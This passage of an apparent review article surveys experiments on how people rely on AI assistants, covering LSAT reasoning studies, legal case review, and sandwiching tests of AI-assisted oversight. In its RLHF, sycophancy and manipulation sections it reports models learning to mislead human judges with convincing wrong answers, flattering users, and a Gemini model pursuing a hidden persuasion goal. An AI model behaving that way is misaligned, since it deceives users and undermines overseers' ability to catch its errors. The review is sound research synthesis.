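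*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a very different result for teams answering questions with AI help. Teams that started with a right answer gave it up for a wrong one from the AI only 1.7% of the time, though this rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on the wrong answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right answer from the AI. The 1.7% can't be compared directly with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, because it is a share of all cases in which the team was initially right, including those in which the AI was right too. But these teams also had their own answer to compare with the AI's, which may partly explain the low rate.

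### Is "surrender" the right word?

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the pooled data from the three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong gave its answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. In another 19.7%, people rejected the AI's answer and gave the right one, which they classify as "cognitive offloading", or using the AI as an aid to one's own thinking. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but were still wrong.

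The labels "surrendered" and "offloaded" describe a thought process, but the researchers assigned them from the final answer. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. A person would count as having offloaded even if they solved the problem alone and opened the chat out of curiosity. To identify surrender, researchers would need to observe whether people checked the chatbot's answer, for example by recording their working.

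Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be reasonable, and the case for it is strongest in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the loss of "I don't know" can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know it was. They never saw the model's name and got no feedback. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on five of the six questions when the researchers tested them, so someone used to such assistants had some reason to expect a right answer. With equal rewards and penalties, it makes sense to answer when the chance of being right is above 50%, and paid participants with AI put theirs at about 74%. Answering was therefore reasonable given their confidence, but that confidence was mistaken.

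There is still evidence that people deferred too much. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as supplying answers they lacked. The lenient scoring weakens this evidence but doesn't eliminate it. A stronger test would tell participants how often the AI had been right on similar questions. If they learned that it was right one time in ten and still almost never said "I don't know", the reason could no longer be that they overestimated its accuracy.

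Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could have caught the AI's errors. In the bat-and-ball problem, it takes a few seconds to check that if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. Copying the AI still worked tolerably well for participants who didn't want to make the effort, because an AI that is right half the time is slightly more accurate than the average unassisted participant. People without AI weren't making much effort either, judging by how much payment and feedback improved their scores. Some of the apparent surrender to the AI may therefore be a lack of interest in the test.

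The flight simulator experiment provides the best evidence of a failure, because the students had perfect instruments in front of them and knew they were perfect. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, since people can miss an unannounced event for several reasons, and training won't address all of them. If, for instance, the aided students had sensibly watched the gauges less to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided students, but they did not do so significantly. They also rated the work as equally difficult and reported just as much effort.

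## Experiments with ordinary assistants and their natural errors

To test whether an assistant leaves people better off overall, researchers give participants a real model that makes its own mistakes. But they often choose questions that the model gets wrong 40% or 50% of the time, a much higher error rate than in everyday use, so these experiments probably understate how much an assistant helps.

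### Logic questions with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. In the first of two studies, 246 people worked with GPT-4o open beside each question and had to send it at least one message before answering. They got 12.98 right on average, compared with 9.45 for 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an older study. The second study is better evidence because it had its own unassisted group. Its participants were also promised a bonus for estimating their own score accurately.

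| Second study | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 207 | 245 |
| Right answers out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 |
| Own estimate of right answers | 13.62 | 17.13 |
| Confidence when right (0–100) | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence when wrong (0–100) | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People with AI got 3.6 more questions right, a very large effect (1.18 standard deviations). GPT-4o averaged 13.65 correct answers on its own, so its users closed about 91% of the gap between unassisted people and the model but on average did not outscore it. The true gain may be slightly larger, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI but only five of the 250 recruited to work with it. Most were excluded for finishing too quickly, and people who rush probably score badly.

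The second study in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* doesn't support the paper's other main finding, which is stated in its title. People overestimated their scores by almost four questions whether or not they had AI. In the first study, AI users had seemed about twice as biased as the older sample, but the difference disappeared once there was a proper control group. AI users were less overconfident in the ratings they gave after each question. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 18 points, compared with about 27 for people without AI.

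People using AI seem to overestimate their scores largely because they overrate the AI. In the first study, people guessed afterwards that GPT-4o alone would have got 17.7 questions right, about four more than it did. Better models could remove this error without any change in the users. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a language model has answered every question on an official test correctly. Someone who copied that model's answers and guessed that they got 17 out of 20 would be underestimating their score. The AUROC scores show that people could barely tell which of their answers were wrong, with or without AI, and this problem may last longer.

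Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that with AI the effect vanished and that weak and strong performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. The second claim is wrong, because in the first study the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. The effect vanished only as a parameter in a statistical model that separates general optimism from weak performers' poorer insight into their own ability. Copying may partly explain this, since it bunched scores around 14 and left fewer detectable differences in ability.

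People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more in both studies, and they performed no better. The correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. The questionnaire recorded what people said they knew, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test score too. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, therefore went too far in telling Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

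### Does it help to see the model's reasoning?

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Ku found that removing these steps lowered leading models' LSAT accuracy by up to eight percentage points. Companies show users the traces, or summaries of them, on the theory that this helps people judge the answers.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 559 people and ten LSAT-style questions, five of which the AI got right. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and could press a button to reveal the answer.

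| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of right answers | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

All three groups beat the AI's score of five, so people corrected more errors than they introduced. Summaries made people trust the AI more but didn't improve their answers. People who saw full traces did significantly worse than those who saw only answers, by about half a standard deviation, yet both groups gave almost identical estimates of their own scores. Confidence ratings were poor in every group. Putting 50% on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any group's average.

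The poor result for full traces is hard to interpret. GPT-5, which the other two groups used, provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the full-trace group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers picked questions on which the two models were equally accurate, but the smaller model's reasoning may have been harder to follow. The button may also have lowered scores if some people never pressed it. The comparison between answers and summaries has neither problem, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer straight away. The experiment had no unassisted group, so it could not show whether any version helped.

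When asked how they had used the AI, 35% of participants who saw full traces described mostly handing the question to it, compared with 27.5% of those who saw summaries. About a fifth of the full-trace group said they had worked out their own answer first and used the reasoning to check it. Another tenth found the traces a burden, and one participant asked the AI to "dumb it down". People who said they plan and monitor their own thinking when they work with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18). Like the result on AI literacy, this suggests that questionnaires are a poor way to identify careful AI users.

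A clearer layout may not help people catch errors. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided solutions to mathematical word problems into self-contained steps, with links showing which steps depended on which. Eighty people each checked four solutions, two of them wrong. People who saw the new layout rated it easier to use and more useful than the other group rated ordinary reasoning. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the other group, a difference well within chance. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new layout ever recognised a mistake in an initial solution, compared with 24 of the 43 others. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

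### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

People often have information that an AI lacks, such as how a job candidate came across in an interview. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning discourages people from using such information. They had 752 people play hiring managers. A formula determined the right decision for each candidate from scores for education, experience and personality fit, and gave personality fit the most weight. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never saw the personality score. Participants saw it for the last 20 candidates but not the first 20, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it.

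The experiment used the answer-first design, and participants earned money for each correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single line of argument, and one saw three lines of argument.

Once participants had the personality score, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the brief, one-paragraph version and 81.7% if they saw the long, three-paragraph one. The brief version was therefore about as persuasive as the long one. The score raised accuracy in every group, by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. The gain was smaller with either version than without reasoning, and both differences are statistically significant.

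Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning crowds out human knowledge. The change in agreement supports this, especially since people had already committed to their own decision and knew what the AI was missing. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because visible reasoning also modestly raised accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when people had no private information and were right to lean on the AI. The smaller gain in accuracy afterward therefore comes partly from a higher starting point. Still, reasoning that makes people trust an AI more seems likely to help when the AI is better informed than they are and hurt when it isn't.

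### Explanations for words and for pictures

Reasoning traces are a by-product of how a model reaches its answer, so an explanation written for the reader might work better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared several kinds of support on LSAT questions and on visual puzzles in which people identify the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each group had 20 science or engineering students, who earned money for correct answers. Each student answered ten difficult questions, six of which the AI got right.

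On the visual puzzles, unassisted students got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of these groups saw only the AI's answer. The other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer, or the probability the AI gave each option. The four groups' scores did not differ significantly, so nearly all of the benefit came from the answer itself.

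On the LSAT questions, the kind of support mattered a great deal. The table gives the available breakdown for both tasks.

| Task and support | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
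| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI alone would have scored 60%. A person with an AI beats it when the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they reject. In the notation used earlier, this means

(1 − M) × w > M × (1 − r)

LSAT students who saw AI-written explanations gained 19 points by correcting the AI's errors and lost about 6.5 by rejecting its right answers, so they scored 72.5% instead of the 60% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Students who saw only the AI's answers gained 11 points but lost 22.5, so they did worse than if they had copied it.

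The results probably differed between the tasks partly because the LSAT explanations were easier to check. An LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so a student can compare a claim with the relevant sentence. On a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the words back into shapes. The AI's probabilities were also more informative on the puzzles, where it often spread them over several options, than on the LSAT, where its wrong answers frequently had probabilities near 100%. But the two experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so they can't establish which of these factors explains the difference.

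Students could have made better use of the puzzle probabilities. Accuracy in that group would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if students had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second and kept their own answer otherwise. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

The 24-point benefit of explanations on the LSAT is hard to reconcile with Fernandes and colleagues' reasoning-trace experiment, where summaries added no benefit on very similar questions. Explanations meant to persuade may be more useful than summaries of the model's working. But the LSAT groups had only 20 students each, so they could easily have differed in ability, and nobody knows how evenly matched they were because the students did not answer without AI first. The reasoning-trace experiment had more than nine times as many people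 per group. It seems safest to conclude that explanations can sometimes help with verbal problems, but not to expect a benefit close to 24 points.

### Professional work

The court study described earlier, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, used a task closer to real work. It randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection cases from Los Angeles with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Both groups had the same 80-minute training, the same checklist of seven legal requirements and up to ten minutes per case. The assistant gave a recommendation on whether each requirement was met and linked its explanation to quotes or tables in the court filings.

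Each group's 204 case reviews involved 1,428 decisions. The published accuracies imply that unassisted students made about 165 errors, the assistant alone about 104, and students with the assistant about 90. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so at most about 52 of their 90 errors can have come from accepting one. In the other 38 or more, the assistant was right, but the student overruled it or ran out of time. Under-reliance may therefore have caused almost as many of these errors as over-reliance did.

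Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Unassisted students wrongly rejected about 143 requirements that the filings did satisfy, and assisted students only about 76. Missed defects fell less, from about 22 to 14 of the 89 in the sample. The Los Angeles court has the opposite weakness. It approved all 92 requests in one random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. A court that seldom rejects anything has few false alarms to eliminate, so the tool would have to help by finding defects that staff miss. It might do this more often there than in the study, because court staff spend only about four minutes on a case.

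The assistant helped most where an answer was hard to find but easy to confirm. Errors fell by 62% for the balance owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, by 48% for the debtor's address and by 47% for the date of the last payment. Unassisted reviewers have to search many pages for these facts, but a reviewer shown the right passage can check them in seconds. Review time for these three requirements also fell by 30% to 34%.

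*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, mostly about interpreting diagnostic information. The majority reported benefits for people working with AI. This contrasts with the trial of medical advice for the public, perhaps because clinicians know which facts matter and can recognise an implausible suggestion. However, the studies defined success inconsistently and usually measured performance on a single task over a short period, so they provide little evidence on whether patients ended up healthier.

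### Why a better AI can be harder to improve on

Researchers had run many experiments with other kinds of AI before most people had used a chatbot. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The LSAT study with GPT-4o found the same pattern, with users doing much better than unassisted people but slightly worse than the AI alone.

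The meta-analysis also found that human-AI combinations tended to outperform both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, but tended to fall short of the AI when it was better. The inequality above helps explain why. Suppose the LSAT students with AI-written explanations had used an AI that was right 95% of the time, and had still accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. They would have gained about 2.4 points by correcting errors but lost about 10.3 by rejecting right answers, so their accuracy would have been 87%. They would have matched the AI only if they had rejected no more than 2.5% of its right answers.

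People would probably learn to overrule such an AI less often, but only if they find out when it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the research behind the meta-analysis, found that most of the studies never gave participants this feedback. People working with an AI tended to do better than either people or the AI alone in studies that combined feedback with explanations from the AI, but worse than the better of the two in studies that gave explanations without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, so it is only a promising hypothesis that feedback made the difference, but the lack of it may explain some of the disappointing results for visible reasoning. Chen and colleagues' hiring managers, for example, made 40 decisions with the AI's help and never learned whether any of them was right.

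## Experiments that change the model and keep the task

Of the designs described earlier, giving two groups the same task with different versions of a model comes closest to an alignment test, because it isolates how developers' choices about training and instructions affect users. When researchers compare an assistant with no assistant, a bad result may also come from the interface or from gaps in the model's knowledge.

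Retraining a model shows how a developer's own methods affect people, but training often changes what a model knows as well as how it argues. Instructing a model to flatter its users takes fewer resources and gives a sharper contrast. It can show how flattery affects people, but not whether ordinary training produces flattery.

### Before and after training on human feedback

Wen and colleagues compared small models before and after RLHF, one that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. They ran the question-answering training twice, once with a reward model trained on people's evaluations of answers to this kind of question and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

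Thirty-five judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether each answer to a question about a passage was right. They could see the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

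| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed the models' accuracy. The bottom row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a harder set of questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance.

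The judges seem to have tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the passages before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540). But the trained passage model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the judges wrote.

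Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Judges were far less likely to accept a wrong answer from these models as correct, which suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### The 2026 critique

The rewards were more flawed than readers could have known from the paper. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut each passage off after 482 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question.

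The reward models scored each argument but were given only the question and the two possible answers, not the passage. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. When the critics repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

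Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

The newer model and the reasoning step could have produced some of that gain. When the critics kept both but went back to shortening the passages and hiding them from the reward model, the model in training did little better than guessing. But its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than one feature of the older set-up.

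Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often can't check a long text either. They have a point, since nobody can read a long passage carefully in three minutes. But the paper doesn't mention this reason, and it is a poor one for hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

The critique's re-run covered only one of the three settings. It omitted the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, though that reward model had the same blind spot. It also omitted programming, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs that judges found hard to read.

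The re-run also used no human judges. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it learns to exploit people, so they expect the effect on people to shrink too. That is plausible, but a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. If judges approved 46.7% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70.2% after it, as in the original experiment, the number of wrong answers they approved would still fall from about 24 to 20 in every 100 answers, because fewer answers would be wrong. An ordinary user would be better off, but a judge whose job was to catch errors would catch only 30% of them instead of 53%. Nobody has measured whether the share of errors that judges catch rises or falls after the corrected training.

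The critics also don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The judges' mistakes in the original experiment were real too. It seems fair to treat the experiment as showing what can happen when a reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones, and to stop citing its numbers as an estimate of what standard training does.

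### Medical questions and eight models

Researchers can avoid such training problems by comparing released models. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions from the US medical licensing exam. The 162 participants reported medical training or clinical experience. They answered each question, read an analysis written by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. Over 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

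The table gives helpful revisions (wrong to right) and harmful ones (right to wrong) as shares of all responses.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Helpful | Harmful | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | +20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% | +18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% | +12.0 |
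| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% | +8.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, imitation training | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% | +8.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference training | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% | +7.0 |

Every model helped more often than it harmed. Most of the models in the table differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show much about alignment, but the last two rows are versions of the same small model at successive stages of training. The first version had learned by imitating example replies, and the second had also learned from choices between pairs of replies. Their accuracy was almost identical, so this pair provides the study's closest equivalent to Wen and colleagues' comparison.

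Preference training roughly halved the rate of harmful revisions, but it also reduced helpful ones. The percentages appear to reflect only about ten harmful revisions without preference training and five with it, so chance could easily explain the drop. The result still doesn't support the idea that preference training generally makes a model's errors more persuasive.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where a model's wording leads people to worse decisions than they would make by using the same information rationally. In one example, a participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no problem. The AI's analysis suggested that the earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant switched to a wrong answer. The researchers attribute the switch to loss aversion, the tendency to give too much weight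 to possible losses.

The example shows why the term is hard to apply. The analysis also made a claim about the patient, and a misleading claim is a problem of content as much as wording. The models in the experiment differed in both content and wording. The most common "bias" the researchers found in participants' explanations was deference to the AI's authority, which appeared in 58.9% of the cases they coded. But for someone who gets 46% of these questions right, deferring to a model that gets 87% right is usually sensible.

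To separate wording from content, the researchers had each model express the same set of medical claims in its own style. They compared two simulated readers, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases. With GPT-5.1's wording, the biased reader's accuracy was less than one percentage point below the Bayesian reader's. With Llama 3.1 8B's wording, it was about six points below. No people took part in this test, and how a language model behaves when told to act biased is weak evidence of how a doctor would react.

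The human experiment also had no group that answered twice without AI. When participants started with a wrong answer and the model was wrong too, they still switched to the right answer 17.4% of the time. Some may have found useful facts in the analysis, but others may have benefited from a second look at the question. A second look may also have led to some of the harmful revisions.

Participants' failure to use correct advice was a bigger problem than misleading advice. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they ended up with the right answer in only 36.4% of cases. A developer who used this test only to reduce harmful revisions could end up with a model whose users ignore it even more.

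### Chatbots that take sides in a quarrel

The medical questions had reference answers, but many of the personal questions people ask chatbots do not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, as the person whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported that person or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat.

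According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers told the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version to treat them as the opposite. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic version.

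| Experiment | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are substantial for a single reply or a short chat. They are smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew much more about those and had already made up their minds. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of those in the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group.

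In the first experiment, the researchers varied warmth separately to check whether participants were reacting to a friendlier tone rather than to the agreement. Warmth made no significant difference to either rating.

Participants preferred the sycophantic version and trusted it more. In the live chat, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that chose between the two versions by user preference would therefore have chosen the one that left people less willing to apologise.

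It is less clear that the sycophantic version misled participants. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support. The gap could therefore come from the sycophantic version making people feel more justified, the other version making them feel more guilty, or both. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict serves as a rough reference answer, and the sycophantic replies moved people away from it. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants had probably behaved well, but the chatbot labelled non-sycophantic was instructed to condemn them too.

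Random assignment still allows a limited conclusion about reasoning. The average rating justified by the facts of the real conflicts should have been the same in both groups, apart from chance. The groups' actual averages were 1.04 points apart, so at least one must have been half a point or more from the justified average, but the experiment can't show which one.

The sycophantic version is probably the realistic comparison, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. In a separate test, 11 models on average supported the person in 51% of Reddit disputes where the forum had found that person at fault. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

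### One-sided facts and flattery

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people. Their design included a baseline that the conflict experiments lacked. The first experiment assigned 1,083 Americans to four groups (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had no special instructions in one group, was told to affirm the participant's view in another and was told to question it in the third. The fourth group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated their attitude and their certainty before and after the chat.

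The second experiment used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Overall, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People again preferred the sycophantic version. They also saw it as unbiased and the disagreeable version as highly biased, so users' ratings of a chatbot's bias may mostly reflect whether it agrees with them.

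The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated the participant or disagreed. The one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, and the validation drove people's enjoyment. This fits the formal models described earlier, in which a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true facts to report. It also suggests that removing only the validation would make a chatbot less pleasant but do little to stop it from entrenching people's opinions.

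A more extreme view on gun control is not an error, and someone who learns good arguments for their position may have reason to become more certain. The self-ratings come closer to having a reference answer. Sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A few minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made them more intelligent, so the higher ratings probably reflect overconfidence, though nobody measured the traits.

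The evidence that sycophancy makes people's answers less accurate is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their attitudes. Instructing a chatbot to be more agreeable did not make people clearly less accurate in either the 2-4-6 experiment or Conlon and Schwardmann's. Users may be better at discounting flattery when they can check an answer, or these experiments may have been too short or too small to detect a drop in accuracy.

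### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

AI companies also run experiments of this kind on their own models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It expands on results the company published with its model Gemini 3 Pro. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts.

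Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100 and then learned more in one of three ways. Two groups chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative techniques in one group, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the other. The third group turned over cards with arguments that also favoured one side.

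Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much they changed people's views, and both changed them more than the cards did. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing views or getting people to stake their bonus. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards.

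Counting only manipulative replies would have made one version look more than three times as bad as the other, but that ratio is a poor guide to how much each version changed people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should measure both the manipulative replies and their effect on people, because trying to manipulate someone is wrong even if it fails.

People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

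The study measures influence better than harm. Someone who moves money to a riskier fund after asking sensible questions may have made a good decision, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chat may have helped people engage with the technical details. The researchers could create a reference answer by making one fund plainly worse for the investor's stated aim, telling the model to promote it, and counting how many people chose it with each version of the model.

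Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that a model that passes in one country would pass in another. Both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal, so the experiment can't show how often the model manipulates people when nobody has told it to persuade them. To measure that, the company would need to test a version without one. To find out whether its training is making models more manipulative, it would also have to repeat the test on each new release.

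## Experiments on people who check AI output

A person who checks an AI system's answers could approve all of them and be right as often as the AI is. Better models make that accuracy harder to beat, so researchers have begun giving checkers AI help and testing whether it makes their judgments more reliable.

### Sandwiching

Such a test needs questions that specialists can answer but the checkers can't, as in the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues described earlier. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this arrangement in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-specialists and specialists. A method that works for non-specialists now might later help specialists supervise a model that knows more than they do.

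Bowman and colleagues used exam questions on many subjects from the MMLU benchmark and questions about long passages from the QuALITY benchmark. With the model's help, participants scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. They described cross-examining the model, for example by asking it for particular facts before asking for an answer, and the researchers suggested that this helped. If so, the result would be encouraging, because careful questioning might still work on a model that knows more than the person judging its answers.

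In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging pattern. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

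A person who answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest can score higher than either would alone, without detecting any error in the model's reasoning. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, and a model gets 65% right both on the questions the person knows and on the others. The person scores about 55 alone and the model scores 65. Together they score 40 + 0.65 × 60 = 79. The gain over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

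The reanalysis doesn't prove this explanation. People probably ask more about questions they find difficult, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The explanation also fits only the exam questions. On the passages, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, and people may have contributed their own reading skill.

### When the judge knows little about the subject

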